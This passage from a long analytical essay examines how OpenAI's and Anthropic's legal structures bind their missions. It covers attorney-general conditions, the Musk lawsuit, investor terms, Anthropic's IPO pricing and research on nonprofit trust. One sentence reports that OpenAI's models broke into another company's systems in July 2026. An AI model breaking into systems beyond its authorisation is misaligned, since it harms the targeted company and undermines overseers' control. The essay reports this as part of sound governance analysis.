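| The company has the same mission as the Foundation | No end date, but the Foundation can approve a change | Attorney general, through 21 days' notice |
| The company publishes the OpenAI Charter | No end date | The public |
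| Only the mission counts in safety and security decisions | While the clause stays in the company's charter | The Foundation |
| The Foundation's safety committee can halt releases | No end date, but its authority can change | Attorney general, through advance notice |
| The committee's chair stays off the company's board but sees its information | No end date | The Foundation |
| OpenAI keeps working to reduce risks to teenagers and others | No end date | Attorney general, at regular meetings |
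| The company gives the Foundation staff and technology free of charge | Until the Foundation agrees in writing to end it | The Foundation |
| A second director serves only on the Foundation's board | Due within a year, with no minimum term | The public |
| Most of the company's directors are independent | No end date | The company's board |
| The company has conflict-of-interest policies and three committees of independent directors | No end date | The company's board |
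| The company reports publicly on its progress towards the mission | At least yearly | The public |
| OpenAI's leaders meet the attorney general | Twice a year for the Foundation, quarterly for the company | Attorney general |
| Directors on both boards take training in their duties | Yearly | The company's compliance chief and outside lawyers |
| Both headquarters stay in California | Subject to the directors' other duties | Attorney general, through 21 days' notice |

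Under the memorandum, disputes over any condition go to the Superior Court in San Francisco, which could presumably order OpenAI to comply. It sets no fine and doesn't provide for undoing the restructuring. Delaware's summary mentions no penalty either, so Jennings would have to rely on her general powers over charities.

A separate California law, SB 53, penalizes AI developers that break their own published safety frameworks. Not For Private Gain points out that the framework OpenAI wrote to comply with that law is narrower than its older voluntary one. For example, the older framework covers models used inside the company, while the newer one mostly covers models released to others. OpenAI may have wanted a simpler document for regulators, but the prospect of fines also gives a company a reason to commit to less.

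Advance notice gives the attorney general time to act but no veto. The 21 days begin only when OpenAI has supplied all the material facts, and the Foundation must pay reasonable costs for outside experts to review the change. If the attorney general still objects, he has to persuade a court. This could matter if the Foundation gave up its Class N shares, because the most important conditions in the table would end with them. Bonta could argue that the directors had breached their duty by giving up shares so valuable to the charity, but he would need to act quickly.

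OpenAI can't cancel the memorandum without the other party's written consent. Bonta's promise not to object also depends on OpenAI having given him all the material facts. If it had misled him, he could still object, though a court might hesitate to unwind a company whose shares had since changed hands many times.

Enforcement ultimately depends on two elected attorneys general whose states benefit from OpenAI's success. According to the memorandum, the company brings California more than $1 billion a year in economic benefits, and the first numbered condition is about keeping the headquarters there. An attorney general may be tough on a large local employer, as Bonta was in 2025, but a successor might have different priorities.

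### Where the mission comes first

The Foundation's directors must put the mission first in every decision, but the company's directors must do so only in decisions about safety or security. In other decisions, they may weigh the mission against shareholders' returns, like the directors of any other PBC. The old operating agreement did not limit the mission's priority to safety and security, so the restructuring narrowed that priority.

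Suppose OpenAI builds a model that can design new medicines. The directors are not allowed to consider the profit from releasing it when they assess whether it might also help someone make a poison, because that is a safety question. Offering the model to poor countries at cost is probably a commercial question, so they can consider profit, even though access for the poor seems central to a mission of benefiting all of humanity.

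OpenAI has not said publicly how it separates safety questions from ordinary business decisions. Not For Private Gain has asked it to publish the contract that gives the safety committee its right of approval, and to say whether the committee reviewed OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon. A military contract could raise serious safety questions, but a board could also treat it as an ordinary sale.

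It's also unclear who could enforce the safety rule against the company's directors. In the California text, OpenAI promises that the company's charter contains the rule. If the directors ignored it, Bonta might have to sue the Foundation for failing to intervene, or argue that the company had broken the memorandum as well as its own charter. A stockholder could sue over the charter, perhaps without owning 2%, because that minimum applies to suits about balancing and this rule doesn't involve any.

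The conditions also cover the OpenAI Charter, which contains an unusual promise to stop competing with, and start helping, a safety-conscious rival that comes close to building AGI first. According to Delaware's summary, the company will use the Charter's principles to carry out its mission. But neither state's conditions specify how close the rival must be or who decides whether it is safe enough. An attorney general would therefore struggle to prove a breach, even though keeping the promise could require OpenAI to give up more than any other commitment it has made.

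### The first year of compliance

*OpenAI Report Card* grades OpenAI's first year under the agreement. It names no authors but mentions their May 2026 letter to Bonta, which suggests it comes from EyesOnOpenAI. LAist describes this coalition as more than 60 California nonprofits that had long wanted the attorneys general to make OpenAI transfer its assets to an independent nonprofit. The coalition therefore appears to be grading an arrangement it opposed.

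The critics fairly conclude that OpenAI met the agreement's minimum requirements for nonprofit control but not its intent. The agreement required two directors who serve only on the Foundation's board, and OpenAI appointed exactly two.

Their criticism on safety is less convincing as a legal complaint. They say that OpenAI removed the word "safety" from its mission statement and dissolved four safety teams in about two years. But the agreement protects the mission as written in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation, so changing the wording elsewhere wouldn't necessarily breach the agreement. The agreement also doesn't require OpenAI to keep any particular team, and some of the teams closed before it took effect. These changes may still be good evidence about OpenAI's priorities.

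The agreement only obliges the company to provide help that the Foundation reasonably asks for, although the critics also say it requires the Foundation to staff its safety committee properly. If the Foundation asks for nothing, its directors would have to answer for the failure under charity law.

Not For Private Gain's September 2026 review cited Zico Kolter's testimony at the Musk trial that the safety committee had twice formally requested delays to models and had met no resistance. But the group found no public sign that the Foundation had staff dedicated to overseeing OpenAI. It also could not tell whether the committee had known about earlier security failures before July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems. The group suggested eight subjects for OpenAI's first annual report, including how the company defines a safety decision and whether the Foundation's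 powers would survive an IPO.

Campaigners can ask officials to act but cannot make them. According to the Economic Security Project, EyesOnOpenAI asked Bonta for an independent valuation of the nonprofit's assets before the IPO and a review of how well the agreement protects against conflicts of interest. It also asked him to investigate the Cerebras contract, Russell reports in *OpenAI skeptics ask Calif. AG Bonta to investigate execs' ties*. Neither OpenAI nor the attorneys general appear to have replied publicly to the report card. Bonta sued OpenAI over safety in November 2026, but under public-nuisance and unfair-business laws that also apply to other companies, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

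### Musk v. Altman

Elon Musk came closer than any other private party to a court ruling on whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission. He had given the nonprofit $38 million, and in 2024 he sued for breach of charitable trust, claiming that OpenAI's leaders had taken an organisation that donors funded for a charitable purpose and used it to enrich themselves and outside investors. He also claimed unjust enrichment, meaning that the defendants had gained unfairly at his expense and the law should reverse it. OpenAI answered that his donations had no conditions attached.

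Musk asked for about $150 billion in damages, Altman's removal and the reversal of the 2025 restructuring, according to The Free Press Journal's *The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits*. On 18 May 2026, after less than two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors unanimously found that he had sued too late. The jury was advisory, so its finding did not bind Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, but she adopted it immediately and dismissed the claims.

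Musk had three years to sue for breach of charitable trust and two years for unjust enrichment. International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) gives the resulting cut-off dates as August 2021 for the first claim, August 2022 for the second and November 2021 for a third. Musk testified that he understood the full extent of OpenAI's change only in 2023. OpenAI replied that someone so close to its early work should have known much sooner, and the jury agreed that he had sued too late.

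The jurors answered only the questions about timing on the verdict form (The Decoder, 2026), so they did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission. Neither Musk nor OpenAI can therefore cite the verdict to prove whether anyone stole a charity.

Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, but it is unclear whether he has. The appeal that International Business Times described in July 2026 is in a separate case, in which his company xAI accuses OpenAI of stealing trade secrets.

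Time limits on lawsuits make it especially hard to enforce a mission that changes gradually. OpenAI created its for-profit subsidiary in 2019 and removed the profit caps in 2025. A donor who sued in 2019 would have had little harm to show, while one who waited for clear evidence might be too late for at least part of the claim. Few donors could afford such a case. Musk could, but he also owned a competitor, which let OpenAI's lawyers portray his lawsuit as sabotage.

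### Whether the legal form matters

Weiss thinks special legal forms add little, because directors of an ordinary Delaware corporation can already favour safety. They may spend money on it if they believe unsafe AI will hurt the business in the long run, through lawsuits, bad publicity or new regulation. Courts rarely overrule directors who are informed and have no conflicts of interest, unless they acted in bad faith or irrationally. Companies can also ask investors to give up some of their rights to sue, and venture capitalists seldom sue founders because a reputation for doing so would drive other founders away.

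This is right when safety is also profitable. Suppose delaying a model would cost a company $1 billion in sales but reduce the chance of an accident by ten percentage points. If the accident would cost the company $20 billion, the delay avoids $2 billion in expected losses, and any board can justify it to shareholders.

The argument is weaker when most of the harm would fall on other people. Suppose the accident would cost the company only $2 billion, because most victims could never win compensation, but would cost the public $200 billion. The delay would then save the company $200 million on average, less than the $1 billion it costs, while saving the public $20 billion. Directors of an ordinary corporation who choose the delay must either pretend that it is good for shareholders or admit that they are sacrificing shareholders' money. Weiss acknowledges that even a waiver from investors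 would not protect directors who deliberately made that sacrifice. PBC directors could say openly that they chose the delay to protect the public. If OpenAI's directors treated the delay as a safety question, they would not be allowed to count the lost sales at all.

Directors who wanted to delay could usually find a business reason that a court would accept, so the main effect of the PBC form is that they don't have to make one up.

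Weiss's argument also fits private startups better than companies with public shareholders, who don't need to stay on good terms with founders. It has an exception for sales. When an ordinary corporation is about to be sold for cash, its directors generally have to seek the best price for shareholders, but a PBC's directors can also consider what the buyer would do with the technology, which could be very important for an AI lab.

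Weiss similarly argues that an ordinary corporation can make a mission enforceable by giving safety-minded outsiders a veto over certain decisions, either in its charter or through contracts that a recent addition to Delaware law expressly allows. Weiss admits that profit-minded shareholders might challenge such an agreement, but doubts that they would often succeed. Anthropic's example partly supports Weiss's argument, because its trust gets its power from specially written terms that an ordinary corporation might also have adopted.

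The parties to a private agreement can agree to end it, a weakness that charities do not share. If founders and investors both want to remove a safety veto, there may be nobody left to object. OpenAI's nonprofit had pledged that its assets were "irrevocably dedicated" to its purpose, so its directors and investors could not simply release one another from the promise. Two officials who owned no shares spent about a year deciding what they would accept.

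Weiss is therefore right about PBC status but much less persuasive about control by a charity. A profit-driven lab could become a PBC knowing that only its own stockholders could sue it for neglecting the public benefit. If it put itself under a charity, it would have to expect a long negotiation with the state before it could leave the charity's control.

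## What investors infer from the structure and what they charge for it

Investors can lose money if they misread a lab's legal documents, so they have more reason than most outsiders to study them. The terms they demand and the prices they pay are therefore evidence of how far they expect the mission to limit profits.

### Reading beliefs from terms and prices

Suppose a company would be worth V to its shareholders without any special structure. With the structure, there is a chance q that someone will one day use it against shareholders' interests, at a loss to them of L. The structure may also add some value G, for example by attracting better researchers or more cautious customers. Investors should then value the company at

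V − qL + G.

If V is $1,000 billion, a 10% chance of a $200 billion loss lowers the value by $20 billion, or 2%. If the mission also adds $20 billion, investors will pay the full $1,000 billion, the same as they would if they thought the structure had no effect. A full price alone can't show whether investors think the structure has no effect or think the mission's benefit offsets the expected loss.

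The terms they negotiate can help, and so can the share price when the company does something unexpected.

| What investors believe about the structure | Terms they ask for | Price after a costly safety decision | Price after the company weakens the structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| It will cost them money | Protection or a discount | Falls | Rises |
| It is harmless | None | Falls | No change |
| It adds value | None, or a promise to keep it | Rises | Falls |

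The table applies to investors who are free to bargain. When many buyers compete for a few shares, an investor who expects the structure to be costly may still accept it without protection, because otherwise someone else will buy the shares.

### OpenAI's funding terms

In the operating agreement of its capped-profit subsidiary, OpenAI advised early backers to think of their money as a donation and warned that it might be "difficult to know what role money will play in a post-AGI world", a line quoted in TechRepublic's *How OpenAI’s Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters* (2025). OpenAI also displayed the warning on its public website, and heise online's *Investments are donations* contrasted it with OpenAI's plans to become a more conventional business.

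Since OpenAI wrote the warning, it is better evidence of what the company wanted investors to believe than of what they believed. They still invested, with their possible return capped at 100 times their investment. OpenAI called that cap "commensurate with the risks in front of us", but those risks included failing to build anything useful, so nobody can say how much of the potential return compensated investors for the nonprofit's control and how much for ordinary technical risk.

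A more specific term exposed Microsoft to a potentially large financial loss. According to TechRepublic, the nonprofit's board could decide when OpenAI had achieved AGI, and Microsoft's existing licences to OpenAI's technology would then end. When OpenAI announced its plan to restructure, Fortune (2024) noted that investors in general also stood to miss out on the financial benefits of AGI.

When OpenAI's restructuring closed in October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft announced that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Microsoft would have had little reason to bargain for a panel if it had been sure the board would never declare AGI against Microsoft's wishes. This is good evidence that at least one well-informed investor expected the nonprofit's powers to matter.

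OpenAI's investors demanded broader protection in October 2024, when they put in $6.6 billion at a valuation of $157 billion. Transformer's *Is OpenAI being fair to its non-profit?* reports that OpenAI promised them it would abandon its structure and become a public benefit corporation within two years. If it failed to restructure, the investment could become debt. Lenders are owed a fixed sum and are paid before shareholders, so neither the profit caps nor the nonprofit's discretion could then have reduced the investors' claim.

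The investors also seem to have been willing to pay for the change. Transformer cited reports that OpenAI planned to compensate its nonprofit with a stake worth about $37.5 billion, almost a quarter of the company at that round's valuation. That would leave a smaller share for everyone else. The $37.5 billion doesn't measure the cost of nonprofit control, though, because it would also have bought out the nonprofit's claim to profits above the caps, and charity law required OpenAI to pay something for that.

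When OpenAI said in December 2024 that investors needed conventional equity, it did not distinguish between the limit on their returns and the charity's control of the board. Investors might have objected to either or both, and OpenAI's plan at the time would have removed both.

SoftBank, a Japanese technology investor, set a similar condition the following spring. It agreed to lead an investment in OpenAI of up to $40 billion at a valuation of $300 billion, the largest private funding round any company had attempted. SoftBank disclosed that the total could fall to $20 billion if OpenAI did not change its legal structure by the end of 2025.

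In May 2025 OpenAI dropped its plan to end the nonprofit's control but kept its plan to replace investors' capped profit shares with ordinary shares. SoftBank went ahead with its investment and had paid in full by the end of the year. This suggests that SoftBank objected mainly to the caps and could tolerate a charity choosing the directors.

That inference needs some caution, because by October 2025 both groups of investors would have given up so much by withdrawing that they might have accepted a structure they disliked. A $1 billion investment made at a $157 billion valuation was worth about $3.2 billion at a $500 billion valuation, ignoring dilution from later share sales. Converting it to debt would have forfeited most of that gain. SoftBank was buying at a $300 billion valuation what others would buy at $500 billion.

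The March 2026 funding round is better evidence because its investors had no earlier deal to protect. They valued OpenAI at $852 billion, more than five times its October 2024 valuation, even though the Foundation still appointed every director. Much of the increase came from the growth of the business, so we can't tell from it how much removing the caps on returns was worth. Still, the round shows that investors were willing to fund a company controlled by a charity when their returns were not capped.

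Investors may have paid so much because they thought the Foundation was unlikely to interfere. Most of its directors also sit on the company's board, and it benefits from a high share price because it owns a large stake. If investors had thought the Foundation's control made OpenAI more valuable, they would have wanted to keep it. But in 2024 and 2025 investors made funding conditional on changing the structure, and none is known to have required preserving it. Most likely, they considered the Foundation's control nearly harmless once they could keep all of their profits.

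### What a prospectus can prove

A company that sells shares to the American public must give buyers a prospectus describing its business and risks. Under the Securities Act of 1933, buyers who lose money can sue the company over a material falsehood or omission without having to show that it meant to mislead them. Its directors and the banks that sell the shares can also be liable unless they checked the document with reasonable care. A false statement in a prospectus is therefore far more expensive than one in a blog post.

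But this liability protects people who lose money. If a lab's prospectus exaggerates its willingness to sacrifice profits for safety and the lab then chases profit, its shareholders will probably gain from the deception and have no losses to sue over. The law therefore punishes a company for overstating its likely returns much more reliably than for overstating its mission. Shareholders could sue if a lab lied about its safety testing and an accident then sank the stock, but only after the harm had happened.

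A prospectus is more useful for checking facts about control, such as who elects the directors and who can change the rules. A company gains little by misstating these facts, because a lawyer can check them against its charter.

### What Anthropic told its shareholders

Anthropic's prospectus, published on 26 October 2026, openly discloses how little say public shareholders will have. The Los Angeles Times column *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) reports that the founders can outvote holders of Class A shares, who should also expect no dividends in the foreseeable future. The columnist writes that shareholders could do "Nothing" about poor management.

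Some less prominent terms strengthen the insiders further. Because the Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect most of the board, Anthropic counts as a "controlled company" under Nasdaq rules. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, this exempts Anthropic from needing an independent committee to nominate directors, and the company used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on its nominating committee. Once most of the founders have left and their special share has gone, the board will split into three groups that serve staggered three-year terms. An investor would then need several years to replace the directors.

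Anthropic also changed the balance of power between the trust and the founders shortly before the sale. In DT Next's *Corporate experiment*, the Harvard law professor Jesse Fried said that a board committee the founders control can now help overrule one of the trust's four board appointments. He thought the changes "watered down" the trust's authority without fundamentally altering how Anthropic is governed. The trust's four appointees make up a majority of the seven-member board, so losing one could leave the trust with only three reliable votes.

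Anthropic promises much less in the document about the mission itself. The Los Angeles Times counted 42 uses of the capitalised term "Company Purpose", but the company gives no assurance that it will achieve that purpose. The Wall Street Journal, in a report carried by Mint, found about 94 pages of risk factors, including the risk that an AI catastrophe could do so much damage that Anthropic would be unable to buy insurance against it.

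Anthropic's governance could produce decisions that conflict with its "short, medium or long-term financial interests" and lower the value of the Class A stock, according to an early copy of the filing described in The Straits Times. The warning includes the long term, which a company would not need to mention if it believed safety always pays off eventually. Anthropic therefore left itself room to make decisions that permanently reduce shareholders' wealth.

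It did not say how much poorer. The amended prospectus, quoted by Financial Express, repeats that a PBC's directors must balance different interests, but it doesn't rank those interests or give an example of a profit the company would refuse. Investors can't use it to estimate L, and the public can't use it to show that Anthropic has broken a promise.

Mowshowitz read the whole filing closely and concluded that Anthropic was playing down both the dangers of AI and its willingness to make sacrifices for safety. On this reading, the company wants credit for a grand mission while sounding as much like a normal business as possible. It presents slowing down as something the industry has to do together, and says it will lose to rivals unless it can use its models to build better ones.

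The filing does not mention future sacrifices, but this is weak evidence about what Anthropic's founders would do. It could mean that the company cares less about safety than its public statements suggest, but a sincere lab that needed tens of billions of dollars would also have wanted to reassure investors. The omission is stronger evidence about what the founders thought investors wanted to hear.

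OpenAI has not yet published a prospectus. In July 2026 a coalition asked the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which reviews prospectuses, to insist on full disclosure of OpenAI's governance risks. The SEC does not appear to have replied publicly. The lack of a public reply is weak evidence of its view, because OpenAI filed its draft confidentially and the SEC normally releases its correspondence about a share sale only after the sale.

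A full disclosure would have to answer questions that OpenAI has left open, such as which decisions the Foundation's safety committee can block. OpenAI could be sued if an answer were misleading, whereas it could not be sued over most of what it has said about its structure so far.

### The price of Anthropic's shares

On 18 November 2026, Anthropic priced its IPO of 980 million shares at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026). The company sold about 956 million of them, raising roughly $79.4 billion before fees, and existing stockholders sold the rest. Anthropic had originally proposed a range of $70 to $78, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic began trading after biggest IPO*, so demand was stronger than the company had planned for.

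Trading began the next day. The stock opened at $111.50 and closed at about $97.17, up 17% on the offer price, as The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) reported. It fell to $73.85 six days after the listing and closed at $121.04 on 3 December, according to the German market report *Anthropic-Aktie vor dem Sprung in den NASDAQ 100* (2026).

Such large swings make it very hard to detect a discount for governance. If the structure lowered the offer price by 5%, buyers would have paid about $87 without it, or roughly $4 more a share, and the price moved by more than that within a single day. There is also no similar company for comparison. According to DT Next, Anthropic was expected to be 30 times as valuable as the next-largest listed public benefit corporation, the software maker Veeva Systems.

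In early October, would-be buyers thought a fair valuation might be as high as $2 trillion. By November, still before the sale, they were discussing $1.2 trillion to $1.3 trillion. The Paypers links the drop to a company briefing on its finances and a sharp fall in technology stocks. Governance may also have contributed, but it is not among the known reasons.

Investment managers showed surprisingly little interest in Anthropic's governance structure before its IPO. Todd Underwood, a former engineering leader at the company, took a stream of calls from them, and few asked about it, DT Next reported. He told the paper that Anthropic would sometimes choose safety over money and that this might put off some investors. Anthropic's investors had been more anxious during OpenAI's crisis of November 2023, TIME reported, but the founders' new voting power may have reassured them. Underwood's account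 is only suggestive, because it is one person's experience and his callers may have asked lawyers about governance and saved their technical questions for an engineer.

Before the filing, PitchBook (2026), a private-markets research company, gave Anthropic 8.0 for "governance optionality" and estimated that the score could end up between 5.5 and 8.5. That was the widest range on its scorecard, and the score could fall much further than it could rise. The uncertainties included whether the founders would get special voting control and whether the trust would keep its status. PitchBook considered Anthropic's structure simpler than OpenAI's, which has several legal entities.

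Axios called Anthropic's PBC status a bigger deal than OpenAI's foundation. The ranking is odd because OpenAI's business is also a PBC and has a charity above it. This suggests even financial commentators may respond more to a familiar label than to the powers behind it.

The Council of Institutional Investors, which represents large pension funds, was more concerned about Anthropic's founders than about its mission. The council has long objected to arrangements that give founders more votes than their financial stake justifies. Its executive director, Glenn Davis, told DT Next that the group would "wait and see", but that the founders were "ultimately" accountable to themselves. This is an ordinary complaint about a technology company, and the council would presumably have made it even if Anthropic had no social mission.

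Mark Levine, the New York City comptroller, who manages the city's pension funds, wrote to Dario Amodei in October asking Anthropic to pause its IPO until it had dealt with concerns about safety, governance and the pace of development. The funds had only about $7 million in Anthropic, according to CNA's *NYC Comptroller Levine urges Anthropic to pause US IPO*, so a threat to sell would have put little pressure on the company.

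Levine's funds will soon own more of Anthropic whether or not he approves, because they track a stock index that was due to include it. A spokesperson quoted in Daily Sabah's *Anthropic asked to delay IPO over AI security concerns* said the funds would "automatically become long-term investors". Index funds buy a company because of its size, regardless of its governance. JPMorgan expected such funds to need about $12.7 billion of Anthropic's stock when it joined the Nasdaq 100 in December, roughly a tenth of the IPO shares at the price on 3 December. These purchases support the share price but don't show whether investors trust the structure.

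Even investors who choose their own stocks may have felt they had to buy. "You have to own it. The question is at what price?" said Paul Abrahimzadeh of the investment firm 1789 Capital, who thought the layered structure might be hard for investors to understand. Investors with that attitude might still demand a discount, but they would have to dislike the governance a great deal before they stayed away.

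### The market's reaction to a safety delay

On 30 November, eleven days after the listing, Anthropic announced that it had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the stock rose about 7% when the market opened. It finished the day up 15.9%, at $106.45, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

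At face value, this fits the belief that the mission makes the company more valuable. A safer company might face fewer lawsuits and win more business from cautious customers. The announcement also came with proposals for laws that would slow the whole industry, and shareholders might welcome a delay that Anthropic's rivals would eventually have to match.

But the stock was already rising for another reason. EconoTimes' *ANT Climbs as MSCI’s Dec. 1 Anthropic Addition Approaches* (2026) reported that it had gained about 11% on the previous trading day and another 3% before Monday's opening. MSCI, which compiles stock indices, was due to add Anthropic the next day, so funds that track those indices needed to buy its shares. Rumours had also spread over the weekend that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in using AI to defeat encryption. They alarmed people who worry about internet security, but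 some investors may have taken them as a sign that its models were ahead of competitors'.

The size of the rise is another reason for doubt. Based on the company's market value at the end of its first day, the stock's gain on 30 November was worth nearly $200 billion. Investors are unlikely to have valued a six-week delay at even a tenth of that, so other news or buying pressure probably caused most of the increase.

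However, investors do not seem to have regarded the delay as a serious loss. If they had, the stock would probably not have risen so far, even with help from index funds. This suggests that they will tolerate a short delay at a company with plenty of money. They might react very differently if Anthropic withheld a finished model for a year while a competitor took its customers.

### Lessons from foundation-owned companies

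Foundation-owned companies have a longer record than nonprofit-controlled AI labs. Earlier research had found, to many economists' surprise, that these companies were on average about as profitable as companies with ordinary shareholders. Henry Hansmann, who developed the contract-failure theory, and the economist Steen Thomsen looked for an explanation in the companies' governance in *Managerial Distance and Virtual Ownership* (2013). They compared 113 foundation-owned Danish companies with one another from 2003 to 2008.

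Hansmann and Thomsen combined several features of each company's governance into a measure called managerial distance, roughly how separate the foundation's board was from the people running the business. Companies with more distance performed better financially. Hansmann and Thomsen suggest that a separate board judges the company by its results, much as an outside investor would, while a board closely involved in management finds it harder to be objective.

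The finding is a correlation, so well-run companies may have been more willing to accept separate oversight. If the explanation is right, separation made Danish foundations better at pursuing profit, whereas OpenAI's critics want fewer people to sit on both of its boards so that the Foundation will be freer to put safety before profit. A more independent OpenAI Foundation might restrain the company more if its directors judged the company mainly by its safety record, or it might behave like a demanding shareholder with a very large stake if they judged it mainly by its returns.

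Stock prices have sometimes shown how much less investors will pay for a company because a charity controls it. In July 2002 the trustees who controlled Hershey announced that they were considering selling the company, and the stock jumped from $62.50 to $78.30. Pennsylvania's attorney general opposed the sale because it might hurt the town where Hershey was based, and won a court order against it. The trustees dropped the plan in September, and the stock fell to $65.

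Jonathan Klick and Robert Sitkoff measured these changes against movements in the wider market in *Agency Costs, Charitable Trusts, and Corporate Control* (2008). They found that the proposed sale raised Hershey's stock by more than 25% and the cancellation lowered it by nearly 12%. They estimated that blocking the sale destroyed about $2.7 billion of shareholders' wealth. They concluded that the trust's control had been making the company less valuable, since investors would pay much more for Hershey without it.

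The 25% jump probably overstates the cost of charitable control. Shares of ordinary companies also rise sharply when a buyer appears, because the buyer usually has to offer more than the market price. Some of the jump was a normal takeover premium that the trust had kept shareholders from collecting. Few buyers could afford a company worth more than $1 trillion, so investors in Anthropic or OpenAI lose much less by giving up the chance of a takeover.

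The Hershey episode is more relevant as evidence about enforcement. Investors revalued the company because they believed an attorney general could keep a charity in control. The equivalent test for OpenAI would be a credible announcement that the Foundation was about to give up its Class N shares. If the company's value hardly moved, that would mean investors had thought the Foundation's control was harmless.

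Mature companies are a poor guide to AI labs for other reasons too. A brewer or chocolate maker can usually pay for new factories out of its profits, so it rarely needs outside investors who might demand a change in its structure. The Danish study also covered only companies that had lasted long enough to be studied, so it left out any that failed because they couldn't raise money. Finally, a nonprofit that controls an AI lab may have to consider whether its most profitable product has become too dangerous to sell, which a foundation that owns a brewery does not expect to face.

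AI labs have to raise money from investors repeatedly. Anthropic has agreed to pay more than $475 billion for computing power over the next seven to ten years, according to Mint. Its cash and short-term investments at the end of June, plus its IPO proceeds, came to about $211 billion. Future revenue may cover the difference, but if it falls short, the company will need more capital. New investors could then ask in return for changes to the structure, which a company that didn't need their money could refuse. OpenAI's investors asked for such changes in 2024.

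### Whether the structure deters capital

The sums these labs have raised make it hard to defend a strong version of Weiss's claim that their structures drive investors away. Anthropic raised $141.1 billion in the six years before its IPO, which was the largest on record. OpenAI's investors valued it at $852 billion while a charity controlled it, and by December 2026 it was seeking more money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion.

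Weiss has a better case on profit caps. In 2024 and 2025 OpenAI's investors attached conditions to tens of billions of dollars, and the company responded by removing the caps. If it had refused, it might have had to build fewer data centres or sell its shares at a lower price. Caps tight enough to limit investors' returns seem to have become too expensive for a lab that needed so much money.

The two labs are also unusual because both had leading models during a boom in AI investment, and investors who disliked their governance had few comparable companies to choose from. The same structure might scare off the only investors interested in a start-up with an unproven product. Nobody would hear about most of these cases, because the founders would drop the structure or the company would never get started.

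Even Anthropic may have paid something for its governance. If the structure lowered its IPO price by 5%, its existing owners gave up about $4.2 billion more in shares to raise $79.4 billion. Weiss would then be right that the structure made capital more expensive, though capital was plainly still available. But a profit-driven lab would have accepted the same discount if a reputation for putting safety first was worth more than $4.2 billion to it.

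## What the public infers from nonprofit status

Investors study a lab's governance because misreading it can lose them money, but most other people have no such reason. A lab that wants its structure to earn public trust therefore needs people to know who controls it and to trust it more as a result. Whether that trust is justified is a separate question. A poll showing that people trust nonprofits, for example, does not show that they know a nonprofit controls OpenAI, or that this control makes ChatGPT safer.

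### Hospitals, nursing homes and child care

The best evidence comes from older industries. Contract-failure theory holds that customers prefer nonprofits when they can't judge a service for themselves. If so, nonprofits should want to advertise their status. *Does Nonprofit Status Signal Quality?* (Malani and David, 2008) tested this by checking the websites and yellow-pages listings of more than 2,800 American hospitals, nursing homes and child-care providers.

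| Share of nonprofits that mention | Hospitals | Nursing homes | Child care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit status on their home page | 18% | 26% | Not checked |
| Nonprofit status anywhere on their website | 61% | 65% | Not checked |
| Nonprofit status in their yellow-pages listing | 2.5% | 7.2% | 2.8% |
| Religious affiliation in their listing, if they have one | 100% | 26% | 56% |

Cost does not explain the low figures. A five-line listing cost between $70 and $140 a month in 2006, and religious hospitals always mentioned their faith. Of 43 accredited child-care providers, 33 mentioned their accreditation. Three hospital marketing directors told Malani and David that they would include nonprofit status because consumers like it, but none of them knew whether their current listings mentioned it.

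Malani and David conclude that the signalling theory has little support, with some reservations. Doctors may already know which hospitals are nonprofits and tell their patients. Some patients may also associate nonprofits with inefficiency, so advertising nonprofit status could deter some and attract others.

Their test covers only what nonprofits advertise, but they cite two surveys of what customers know. Elizabeth Mauser found in 1993 that 56% of parents using nonprofit day-care centres knew their centre was a nonprofit. Only 14% said this had been important in choosing it. After a series of scandals at Columbia/HCA, a for-profit hospital chain, 30% of people in a Roper Center poll thought it was a nonprofit, 12% knew it was not, and the rest said they didn't know. If many parents don't know the status of a day-care centre they deal with in person, ChatGPT's users are unlikely to know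 more about who elects OpenAI's directors.

People who do think about nonprofit status have mixed views of it. Malani and David summarise a review by Mark Schlesinger, Shannon Mitchell and Bradford Gray of American surveys from 1985 to 2000. About two-thirds of respondents considered nonprofit hospitals more trustworthy, yet most thought for-profit hospitals gave better care. A third could not give a coherent definition of nonprofit ownership. People might similarly trust a nonprofit-controlled AI lab's intentions but doubt that it is the best at making a model safe.

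Evidence on whether nonprofits deserve more trust is also mixed. In a 2002 study that Malani and David describe, Shin-Yi Chou compared nursing-home residents whose families could monitor their care with residents who had no family to do so. Nonprofit homes gave better care than for-profit homes to the residents without family, but no better care to the others, as one would expect if nonprofit status matters most when nobody is watching. But residents without family did not seem to seek out nonprofit homes, which suggests that nonprofit status committed the homes to better care without signaling this to the people who would benefit. Malani and David note that Chou did not adjust for price, and that families or courts could have checked many of the health outcomes.

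Jones, Propper and Smith (2017), in *Wolves in sheep's clothing*, found that when American consumers got more information about the quality of nursing homes, the nonprofit share of the market fell, partly because homes closed and partly because some became for-profits. The lowest-quality nonprofits were the most likely to leave. This suggests that some poor homes had been benefiting from the good reputation of nonprofits, which is the kind of imitation the signalling model predicts. Hwang and Lund similarly argue that published university rankings now give parents better evidence of quality than nonprofit status does. If independent testers could measure how safe each AI model was, the public would have less need to rely on the developer's structure.

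### Trust in AI companies

Americans have little trust in AI companies, and labs with unusual structures do not seem to be exceptions. Anthropic (2026) paid for a YouGov survey of 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over, conducted in November and December 2025. Only 15% trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, the lowest figure for any institution in the survey. The figure was 20% for the federal government and 43% for independent experts. Anthropic had little to gain from this result, so sponsor bias is less of a concern.

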